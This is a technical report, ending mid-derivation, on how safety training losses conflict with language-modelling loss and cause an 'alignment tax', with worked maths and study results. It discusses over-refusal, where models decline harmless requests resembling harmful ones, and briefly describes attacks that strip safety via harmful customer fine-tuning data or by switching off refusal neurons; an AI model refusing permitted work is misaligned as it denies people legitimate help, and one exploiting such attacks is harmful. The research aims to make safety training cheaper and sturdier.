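# Gradient conflict between safety losses and language modelling

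## Safety losses and the main training gradient

Learning to predict text gives a language model knowledge and skill, but no tendency to decline requests. A model that can explain how vaccines work can often explain how toxins work too. Developers therefore add training objectives meant to make the model safer. These objectives change the same parameters that hold its general ability, so improving either safety or ability can harm the other. After safety training, models can score lower in mathematics, translation or reading comprehension, and researchers disagree about how much of this loss is unavoidable.

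### Parameters, losses and update steps

The internal numbers are the network's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. A loss is a function that turns the network's performance on some data into a single number, lower being better. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Training repeats one move, the update step: compute the gradient on a small batch of data, then shift every parameter a little in the opposite direction. With $\theta$ for all the parameters together and $\eta$ for the step size (the learning rate), the step is

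$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta).$$

Most developers use a refinement of this rule called AdamW, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes as the default optimiser for every stage of training. AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient using running averages of recent gradients, so the actual step differs somewhat from the plain gradient. With either rule, the gradient describes how the loss changes only for small moves from the current parameters, and it changes as the parameters move.

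### From text prediction to an assistant

The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining. The model reads a vast body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The next-token prediction loss, here called the main loss, is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that did come next:

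$$L_{\text{main}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) illustrates next-token prediction with the sentence about the quick brown fox. If the model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.5 after "The quick brown fox", that position adds 0.69 to the loss, and if the probability is 0.01, it adds 4.6. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the base model produced by pretraining treats an instruction as text to continue rather than a command to carry out.

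Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It keeps the next-token loss but replaces the open-internet data with a much smaller set of prompts and good responses. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this stage in turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on a score instead of an example answer. In the InstructGPT work, people ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, a reward model learned to predict their rankings, and an algorithm called PPO then adjusted the language model to increase its predicted reward. A KL penalty, which grows as the language model's output probabilities diverge from those of the SFT model, discourages the language model from exploiting flaws in the reward model.

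Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar aim but doesn't need a separate reward model. It trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It measures both probabilities against those of a frozen copy of the starting model, which plays the same role as the KL penalty.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts which changes training can make, regardless of the loss. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds a learned correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-16 correction, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

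### The weighted sum and three families of safety loss

The simplest way to train for ability and safety together is to add the two losses:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{main}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the weight of the safety loss, so that one unit of safety loss counts as much as $\lambda$ units of main loss. Each update follows the sum of the main gradient and the safety gradient multiplied by $\lambda$. If a safety update makes the model worse at French, the main gradient grows in the direction that would repair the damage, which changes later updates. Progress stops where the main gradient and the weighted safety gradient cancel.

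Safety losses fall into three broad families, according to what they act on. Refusal training acts on the output, using examples, preferences or rewards to teach the model to decline harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simple dataset for this, DirectRefusal, and trained on it with ordinary SFT. Each harmful question in the dataset is followed by a short fixed passage of "thinking" and then a refusal.

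A representation penalty acts on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known example, circuit breakers, in 2024. One term of their loss pushes activations on harmful content away from their directions in the original model, and a second term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values.

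Erasure objectives are meant to remove knowledge from a model. To try to remove knowledge of dangerous pathogens, for example, a developer can raise the next-token loss on a forget set of texts about them while keeping the loss low on a retain set of other texts. The retain set restores part of the main loss during training, and the second term of the circuit breakers loss does something similar for activations. Plain refusal training has no such term unless the developer adds one.

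### Training on the safety loss alone

Much safety fine-tuning in fact leaves the main loss out of the sum. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the standard update as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

with no term for general ability at all. Pretraining has finished, the developer loads the finished model, and every step from then on follows the safety gradient. A researcher can still compute the main gradient at any point, by running general text through the model, and can check whether the two disagree. But the conflict is then with an objective that nobody is training any more. If a step raises the main loss, nothing in the next step pulls it back down.

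InstructGPT shows how much this omission can matter. Rewritten as a loss to minimise, the objective of Ouyang and colleagues was

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big) + \gamma\, L_{\text{main}}(\theta),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the KL penalty and of the pretraining loss. This is a weighted sum of the kind above, with $\lambda$ equal to $1/\gamma$ and the first two terms in the place of the safety loss. (The fit is loose. During training the labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness, so the reward was only partly about safety.) In the plain version of the method $\gamma$ was zero. The resulting models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, among them the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and translation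 from French to English.

Ouyang and colleagues then tried two remedies. Setting $\gamma$ above zero, so that updates on pretraining text ran alongside the reward updates, reduced the performance losses on every dataset. The model even scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and labellers liked its outputs about as much as before. Strengthening the KL penalty by raising $\beta$ worked much less well. The reward fell significantly, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. This makes sense because the penalty keeps the model near its earlier behaviour only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which exercise a small part of what it can do. Even with the pretraining updates, the model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation, and the experiment does not show whether better tuning would have closed that gap.

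### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues called these losses an "alignment tax", a phrase then about three years old. The earliest use in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is competent, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The *alignment tax* page on the forum LessWrong uses the term in the same broad sense, which includes extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. It adds that there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system if the tax is zero, and that an aligned system is useless if the tax is maximal.

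The worry behind the metaphor is about incentives. If safe models are noticeably weaker, some developers and customers will choose the unsafe ones.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, reported early and reassuring measurements of the alignment tax for language models, but the interventions they tested were mild. They placed a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant before the model's input. They also tried "context distillation", which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse but improved models of 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, both techniques lowered scores slightly at every model size, though the formatting of the questions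 affected scores far more than the prompt did. These experiments did not involve refusal training, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance.

Later papers narrowed the term to lost ability, and this report uses it in that sense from here on. Two formulas from 2026 treat improvements differently. Sun, Zhang and colleagues subtract the general-ability score after safety training from the score before it, so a model that improves has a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for models that reason at length before answering, uses the drop in reasoning performance and counts any improvement as zero. Both formulas compare the model with an earlier version of itself, but it would be more useful to compare it with the best that training could have achieved at the same level of safety.

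Surveys disagree about whether safety training must reduce a model's general performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) assumes so in its definition, stating that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together but does not support assuming that the performance loss is unavoidable. The second position is safer because a definition cannot settle an empirical question, and the InstructGPT result shows a performance loss that shrank a great deal when the training changed.

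### Did safety require the loss?

In the sharpest example, Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step. They fine-tuned all its parameters for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, once with DirectRefusal and once with examples from SafeChain, a dataset in which long reasoning comes before the answer. Neither run included mathematics or other general data. The DirectRefusal run took about ten minutes on eight GPUs.

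| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 30.80 |

The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME24 and MATH500) and one set of doctoral-level science questions (GPQA). The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to 1,000 harmful test questions that an automatic classifier judged harmful. After DirectRefusal, the model almost never gave harmful answers. But it solved 244 of the 500 MATH500 problems, down from 458, and scored lower on all three tests than it had before reasoning training.

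The table alone does not show whether the loss of mathematical ability after refusal training was necessary for safety or caused by the training procedure, though it is hard to see why declining to help with a crime should take away the ability to do algebra. SafeChain reduced accuracy far less but left the model giving harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions, so the two runs do not compare accuracy at the same level of safety. Huang and colleagues describe a seemingly unavoidable trade-off, but they limit that finding to the sequence they tested, in which safety training follows reasoning training.

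Several features of the procedure could have harmed the model's reasoning. Every DirectRefusal example rewards a very short train of thought, and a model that learns to think briefly about everything will do badly at competition mathematics. The text also came from outside the model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests the effect of this second feature by refining the safety data to be closer to what the target model would write. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, with safety maintained, and the loss of reasoning grew with the distance between the data and the model. In the same experiments, ten examples were enough to produce effective refusal. These results indicate that at least part of the drop in reasoning was not a necessary result of learning to refuse.

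SAVeR² goes further and trains on safety and reasoning data together. Sun and colleagues report that it effectively eliminates the tax on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. This is strong evidence against a large, unavoidable loss of reasoning ability, but there may still be some loss when the tax is zero by their formula. Joint training includes reasoning problems, which can raise reasoning scores by themselves and hide a loss caused by safety training. The method also changes the rewards, the choice of examples and the update rule at once, so the result does not show which changes mattered.

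Sun, Zhang and colleagues, who study gradient interference, list poorly chosen data, badly specified objectives, miscalibrated refusal, optimiser settings and sensitive benchmarks as other possible sources of the tax. To separate the part of the tax that safety requires from the rest, one would have to compare the safety-trained model with the best model of the same kind that refuses just as reliably. Huang and colleagues could compare theirs only with the model they started from.

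## What gradient conflict is and how it is measured

One suspected cause of the alignment tax is that updates which lower the safety loss also raise the language modelling loss. Researchers can check for this during training, without waiting for benchmark scores, by comparing the gradients of the two losses, though the result is easy to misread.

### The inner product and the cosine

Let $g_m$ be the gradient of the main loss and $g_s$ the gradient of the safety loss, both at the current parameters. Their inner product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results:

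$$g_m \cdot g_s = \sum_i g_{m,i}\, g_{s,i}.$$

A parameter contributes a positive amount if moving it one way would lower both losses, and a negative amount if any move that lowers one loss raises the other. Gradient conflict means that the total is negative. Dividing the inner product by the lengths (norms) of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_m, g_s) = \frac{g_m \cdot g_s}{\|g_m\|\,\|g_s\|}.$$

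The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular gradients and −1 for opposite ones. It has the same sign as the inner product of the gradients, so either can detect conflict, but the cosine does not depend on their size. The term "conflicting gradients" comes from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), a paper about training one network on several tasks at once.

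### When a joint step raises the main loss

For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the parameters, the main loss changes by about $g_m \cdot \Delta\theta$. A step on the weighted sum moves the parameters by $\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(g_m + \lambda g_s)$. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta L_{\text{main}} \approx -\eta\left(\|g_m\|^2 + \lambda\, g_m \cdot g_s\right).$$

The squared norm is the progress that the main loss would make if nobody were training for safety. The other term is what the safety gradient adds to that progress or takes away. The main loss therefore rises only if

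$$\lambda\, g_m \cdot g_s < -\|g_m\|^2.$$

A negative inner product is not enough by itself. Suppose the main gradient has norm 1, the safety gradient has norm 4 and their cosine is −0.3, so their inner product is −1.2. The table gives the first-order change in each loss, in units of the learning rate.

| Step follows | Change in main loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss only | −1.0 | +1.2 |
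| Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | −0.4 | −6.8 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 2 | +1.4 | −30.8 |
| Safety loss only | +1.2 | −16.0 |

At λ = 0.5 the main loss still falls, at 40% of its rate without the safety loss, but at λ = 2 it rises. It starts to rise when λ passes about 0.83, although the cosine is −0.3 throughout. If the main gradient had norm 4 and the safety gradient norm 1, the inner product would still be −1.2, but λ would have to exceed about 13 before the main loss rose.

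The last row describes fine-tuning on the safety loss alone, where any conflict at all raises the main loss.

A strongly negative cosine is also compatible with good training. Joint training on a weighted sum of the two losses stops where $g_m = -\lambda g_s$. Unless both gradients are zero there, their cosine is exactly −1, even if the model has reached the best available trade-off between the losses. The cosine at one point describes only how the losses would change next, so it can't be used to tell whether a better model exists elsewhere.

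### Why training on one prompt changes another

Refusal data and general data contain different prompts, and it isn't obvious why a lesson about one should affect the other. The link is that the same parameters produce both answers. For a prompt $x$, the network computes a list of scores $z(x)$, one for each token in its vocabulary, and converts them into probabilities $p(x)$. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of the rate at which each score changes with each parameter. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient of the next-token loss is

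$$g(x) = J(x)^\top r(x), \qquad r(x) = p(x) - e_y,$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. The vector $r(x)$ is the model's error at its output. For two prompts $x$ and $x'$, the inner product of the gradients is then

$$g(x) \cdot g(x') = r(x)^\top \left[ J(x)\, J(x')^\top \right] r(x').$$

The matrix in brackets, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much the two Jacobians overlap. Its entries are large when the same parameters affect the scores for both prompts. When the overlap is zero, a small gradient step on one prompt leaves the other prompt's scores unchanged to first order, whatever the two correct answers are.

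*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) analysed fine-tuning in this way, following how training on one example changes the model's predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same decomposition to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It considers only the first token of each response, because the full sequence makes the formula much more complicated.

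A toy case shows how over-refusal can arise. One prompt asks how to kill a person and another asks how to kill a frozen computer process. Suppose the model has only two possible opening tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. On the harmful prompt, the model gives refusal a probability of 0.2 where the target is 1, so its error is (−0.8, 0.8). On the harmless prompt, it gives refusal a probability of 0.1 where the target is 0, so its error is (0.1, −0.1). If the overlap matrix is a number $k$ times the identity matrix, the inner product of the two gradients is −0.16$k$. Both prompts are how-to questions containing the word "kill", so $k$ is probably large, and learning to refuse the first makes the model more likely to refuse the second. For a request to translate a French sentence, $k$ would be much smaller.

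The overlap between Jacobians does not depend on the training method. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the decomposition from supervised fine-tuning to DPO and to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with the loss entering through the error term. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, for a single step, two examples influence each other equally. This symmetry is visible in the inner product above, which stays the same when $x$ and $x'$ are swapped. The same paper notes that Ren and Sutherland found the relative influence of one example on others to be roughly stable during fine-tuning. If so, a measurement of overlap taken before safety training should still be somewhat informative afterwards.

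### Damage from curvature

In the toy case, the conflict would vanish if the model already answered the harmless question with certainty, because its error there would be zero. The same thing happens to the whole main loss near a minimum. Adding the next term to the approximation gives

$$\Delta L_{\text{main}} \approx g_m \cdot \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\, \Delta\theta,$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the main loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum $g_m$ is zero. The first term disappears, the cosine has no meaning, and moving the parameters can still do harm. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses this argument to explain why networks forget an earlier task while learning a later one: forgetting depends on how far the parameters move and how sharply the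 first task's loss curves.

For example, moving a distance of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 50 raises the loss by 0.25, while the same move in a direction with curvature 0.5 raises it by 0.0025. Doubling the distance quadruples the increase in either direction. The safety gradient affects this calculation only through the displacement it produced. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) likewise argues that the loss on old data depends on the displacement, not on whether backpropagation or another training method produced it.

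More pretraining would usually improve a pretrained language model, so the model is not exactly at a minimum of its main loss, and both terms matter. But the main gradient may be small by the time safety training starts, so a cosine near zero at that point is weak evidence that the alignment tax will be low.

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested the curvature account on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model on one task and then another, using three capability tasks and three safety tasks with 2,261 examples each. After the first task they estimated the largest curvature of its loss in any direction, and after the second they measured how much accuracy on the first had fallen. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. Two of the three safety tasks, recognising toxic text and avoiding social bias, had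 much sharper minima than the capability tasks. The correlation is strong, but it comes from six tasks and one model, and they computed the curvature from only 50 training examples.

Curvature can also create a conflict that did not exist at the first step. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) study the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning on a harmless task such as mathematics makes a model less safe. They assume that the starting model is optimal for safety, so that only curvature can reduce its safety, and that this curvature is concentrated in a few directions. A random step in a model with billions of parameters would almost entirely miss those directions, but fine-tuning steps are not random. The gradient of the new task changes as the parameters move, and they prove that under certain conditions it bends the path into those directions even if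 it was perpendicular to them at first.

The distance travelled in the sensitive directions then grows at least in proportion to the square of training time. Damage grows with the square of that distance, and so with the fourth power of time, so doubling the training does about sixteen times the harm. This result applies only to early training and depends on the new task's curvature pushing the path in the wrong direction. The mathematics would be the same if safety and ability swapped roles, so a measurement at the start of safety training could show no conflict with the main loss and still miss most of the eventual damage.

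*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* attributes the worst interference between tasks to a "tragic triad" of conflicting gradients, high curvature and a large difference in gradient size. Its experiments with two reinforcement learning tasks support this explanation.

### What changes the measured cosine

The derivation above assumed plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, instead divides each entry of the averaged gradient by the typical recent size of that entry. Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *MAdam*, derive the first-order change in each loss under this rule:

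$$\Delta L_{\text{main}} \approx -\eta\, g_m^\top D^{-1} \bar g,$$

where $\bar g$ is the running average of the gradients that Adam receives and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of typical sizes. Rescaling can reverse the sign. Take a model with two parameters, a main gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (1, 1). Their inner product is 2, so a plain step on the safety loss would lower the main loss as well. Now suppose that recent safety gradients have had a typical size of 10 in the first parameter and 1 in the second. Leaving the averaging aside, Adam follows (0.1, 1) instead of (1, 1). The inner product with the main gradient becomes −0.7, and the step raises the main loss. Liu and colleagues demonstrate a reversal of this kind on a synthetic problem with two tasks. Rescaling can also turn an apparent conflict into agreement.

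Adam also removes much of the effect of a gradient's overall size. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) show mathematically that Adam is partially invariant to the scale of the losses. The ratio between the main and safety gradients still affects the update when a developer adds them together before passing them to Adam.

A better test would compare the main gradient with the step the optimiser actually takes. *ORACLE* (Grover, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that solve physics equations. The method computes the optimiser's proposed step, checks whether it would increase the constraint loss, and corrects it if so. It improved on or matched the ordinary optimiser in 30 of 32 combinations of problem and optimiser. The experiments did not include language models, but the check would apply to them without change.

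Batch noise can also distort the measured cosine. Researchers estimate each gradient from a small sample of text, and the sampling error makes the measured gradient longer. If the squared length of the error is three times that of the true gradient, the measured norm is twice the true norm. When this is true of both gradients and their errors are independent, a true cosine of −0.3 is measured as about −0.075 on average, and single batches can give either sign. Larger batches reduce the problem. In experiments with *GCond* (2025), a method for training on many tasks, sampling only some of the gradients gave nearly the same learning curves as computing all of them when the effective batch contained 6,144 examples.

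Noise matters especially for studies that count conflicting steps. Two unrelated gradients have a negative inner product about half the time, so a high count may mean very little. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) recorded the share of conflicting task pairs in each training epoch and found that this share did not correlate well with performance.

The result also depends on which parameters are included. Random directions in a space of a billion dimensions have cosines of around 0.00003, so even related gradients can look almost perpendicular when most parameters are irrelevant to the relation. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of training examples with the direction from an aligned model back to its pretrained version. To deal with this problem, they used only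 the 1,000 parameters that alignment had changed most in each part of the network they examined. The average cosine for examples with large gradients was 0.276 in one component of the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B and −0.004 in the middle layers. A cosine for the whole network would have hidden the high value in the last layer, while a cosine for the last layer alone would exaggerate how far the whole network is affected.

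### Conflict with harmful and harmless user data

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, measured conflict in a setting where one would expect to find it. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a customer can include harmful questions with compliant answers. Yi and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 training examples, mixing harmful examples with an ordinary task, by default judging whether film reviews are positive or negative. Their safety loss used 100 trusted examples. They trained with LoRA, mostly on Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google. The cosine between the gradients of the user's loss and the safety loss fell steadily as the share of harmful data grew:

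| Harmful share of user data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

When the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad removes the part of the user gradient that opposes the safety gradient, then adds the two. Yi and colleagues tested it with harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the user data. After plain fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe responses to 49.4% of harmful test prompts on average. SafeGrad reduced this to 4.0%, while accuracy on the film reviews fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%.

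Besides removing the conflict, SafeGrad replaces the usual loss on refusal examples with a KL loss that keeps the model's output probabilities on harmful prompts close to those of the original, safe model. With 20% harmful data, plain fine-tuning gave 54.1% unsafe responses, mixing safety examples into the user's data without correcting gradients gave 32.7%, SafeGrad with the usual refusal loss gave 11.7%, and the full method gave 4.4%. The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% comes closest to isolating the effect of the gradient correction, but the two methods also differ in how much safety training the model gets. SafeGrad provides more than simple mixing because it computes a safety gradient at every step and gives it the same weight as the user gradient.

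The conflict in these experiments comes from contaminated data. The user's examples teach the model to comply with harmful requests, and the safety examples teach it to refuse them. The prompts are similar, so their Jacobians overlap, but the target answers are opposite. No optimiser could satisfy both sets of examples, and a developer would not want it to. A conflict between safety and ability is different, because the developer wants to reduce both losses. The first figure in the table, a cosine of 0.02 with clean data, shows no conflict of this kind, but it comes from an undemanding task and is weak evidence about mathematics or programming.

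Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, did find conflict with clean data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 examples of the same kind of film-review task while training it to resist attacks on its safety. They report that the inner product between the user gradient and the safety gradient was negative in "a large fraction" of steps, but give no percentage. Unrelated gradients would conflict in about half of all steps, so that description alone does not show that the two gradients systematically conflict.

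Gao and colleagues' comparison of training methods is more informative. When two gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random and removes the part that opposes the other. With this correction, the model classified 92% of reviews correctly. When the gradients were simply added, accuracy fell to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two balanced answers. The model also became less safe. An attack that switches off the neurons most involved in refusal succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 4% for the full method.

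NeuronGuard's safety loss probably explains much of the contrast with SafeGrad's figure for clean data. It has three parts. The first trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, the second trains it to refuse them even with its main safety neurons switched off, and the third keeps its outputs similar with and without those neurons. All three use only harmful prompts, so nothing in the safety loss trains the model to keep answering harmless ones. Training neurons that previously had other functions to produce refusals could also interfere with the user's task.

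Gao and colleagues tried halving and doubling the weight of the safety loss, but only with the correction in place, and accuracy stayed between 89% and 93%. They did not report whether a smaller weight would have prevented the uncorrected version's fall to 59%. By the first-order formula it might have, so the fall could be due as much to a badly chosen weight as to a conflict that only a correction can fix.

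### Conflict in individual attention heads

A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, contains hundreds of attention heads, small units that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on as it processes each new one. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, asked whether conflict is concentrated in some of them. Before any safety training, they computed a safety gradient from 500 harmful prompts and an ability gradient from 500 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this separately for each head $h$ and combined the cosine with a measure of the head's importance:

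$$C(h) = \frac{1 - \cos\big(g_s(h), g_m(h)\big)}{2} \times S(h).$$

$S(h)$ was found by switching the head off and recording the change in MMLU accuracy and in refusals. The factor is above 1 for heads that rank higher in importance for ability than for safety, and below 1 for heads that rank higher for safety.

Their method, CAST, ranks the heads by this score and trains only the quarter with the lowest scores. To test the ranking, Cai and colleagues trained different quarters of the heads on the same 10,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. The table gives the average score on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, then the average rate of safe responses on three sets of harmful prompts. All figures are percentages, and those for the trained models are averages over three runs.

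| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| High-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Low-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

In all three models, training the low-conflict heads preserved 5 to 18 percentage points more ability than training the high-conflict heads. The low-conflict versions of Llama and Qwen were also slightly safer, so less effective safety training does not explain the difference in those models. The low-conflict version of Mistral was less safe, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

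Choosing low-conflict heads instead of random ones preserved only 2 to 4 more points of ability. On Llama and Qwen, training a random quarter of the heads instead of all of them had saved about 21 points. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from changing fewer parameters, although this also reduced safety somewhat on Qwen and Mistral. The result fits the curvature argument that damage depends on how far the parameters move as well as in which direction.

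Cai and colleagues report correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between the average conflict score of a group of heads and the ability lost per unit of safety gained, based on only four groups per model. The score no longer predicted this loss reliably when they used only the cosine or only the importance measure. The results therefore do not show that the cosine alone identifies the dangerous heads, since a head can have strongly opposed gradients and still matter little to the model's performance.

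Combining head selection with gradient projection, the kind of correction used in SafeGrad, narrowed the gap between high-conflict and low-conflict heads to about 3 points on Llama and 2 on Mistral, but the gap stayed above 18 points on Qwen. The map of conflict was fixed before training, so it did not reflect later changes in the gradients. The experiments covered only the query weights, one of several sets of weights in each head. The feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters, were not tested.

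Part of the ability that the fully trained models lost may have been the habit of reasoning step by step. When asked how many frogs live in two lakes, one with 45 frogs and the other with 20% fewer, a fully trained model replied "66" with no working. The model with only low-conflict heads trained calculated 36 for the second lake and reached the correct total of 81. On another question the fully trained model gave the right answer, again with no working. Worked solutions in the training data might have preserved the habit.

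## When a safety cost is intrinsic

Whether making a model safer must make it less capable depends on all the models that training could have produced, not just on the gradients at one point. Some engineering trade-offs are intrinsic in this sense. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a simple controller whose average performance falls when it is designed to withstand the worst disturbances. It describes the corresponding trade-offs in language models as poorly understood. Definitions from multi-objective optimisation help to distinguish an intrinsic trade-off from a badly trained model.

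### The Pareto front

If two models differ only in their parameters, one dominates the other when it is at least as good on both the main loss and the safety loss, and better on at least one. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of loss pairs that Pareto-optimal models reach. A developer whose model is on the front can get more safety only by giving up ability. If the model is not on the front, some other setting of the same parameters would improve one loss without making the other worse.

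Nobody can compare a large model with every alternative, so researchers fall back on a local condition. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, call a point Pareto-stationary if some weighted average of the gradients is zero there:

$$\alpha\, g_m + (1-\alpha)\, g_s = 0, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

A model is Pareto-stationary when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, or when one of them is zero. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary. The converse holds if both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and the gradients cancel when both are given positive weights, but the losses of neural networks are not convex. If both losses have a shallow dip in one place and a deeper dip elsewhere, a model at the bottom of the shallow dip is Pareto-stationary even though another model has lower values of both losses. Several training algorithms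 seek Pareto-stationary points, but reaching one does not prove that the remaining loss was necessary.

### Conflict without a trade-off, and a trade-off without conflict

Suppose a model has two parameters, a main loss of $(x+y-1)^2$ and a safety loss of $(x+2y)^2$. At the point (0, 0.25), the main loss has gradient (−1.5, −1.5) and the safety loss has gradient (1, 2). Their inner product is −4.5 and their cosine is about −0.95, a much stronger conflict than the −0.16 that Yi and colleagues measured when all the user data was harmful. A small gradient step on either loss alone raises the other.

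Yet both losses are zero at (2, −1). Both fall along the entire straight line to that point, and each is a quarter of its starting value at the halfway mark. The cosine between the gradients stays at −0.95 until they vanish at the end. Local conflict therefore does not guarantee a final trade-off. The line is 77 degrees from the steepest descent direction of the main loss and 85 degrees from that of the safety loss, so a step down either gradient alone would make little progress along it.

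Measuring the gradients early in training can also miss a final trade-off, because the two losses may not conflict until later. Suppose a model has a single parameter $x$, with main loss $(x-1)^2$ and safety loss $(x+1)^2$. At $x=3$ the gradients are 4 and 8, so their cosine is 1 and a small step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. The gradients agree until $x=1$, where the main loss is zero and the safety loss is still 4. Lowering the safety loss further raises the main loss. The Pareto-optimal models are those with $x$ from −1 to 1, and none of them brings both losses to zero.

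The two examples may help explain why *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* found that the share of conflicting gradients is a poor guide to performance.

### Splitting the total cost

Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained model and $s = L_{\text{safe}}(\hat\theta)$ the safety loss it achieved. Let $M^*$ be the lowest main loss that any model of the class can reach, and let $m(s)$ be the lowest main loss among the models whose safety loss is at most $s$. Then

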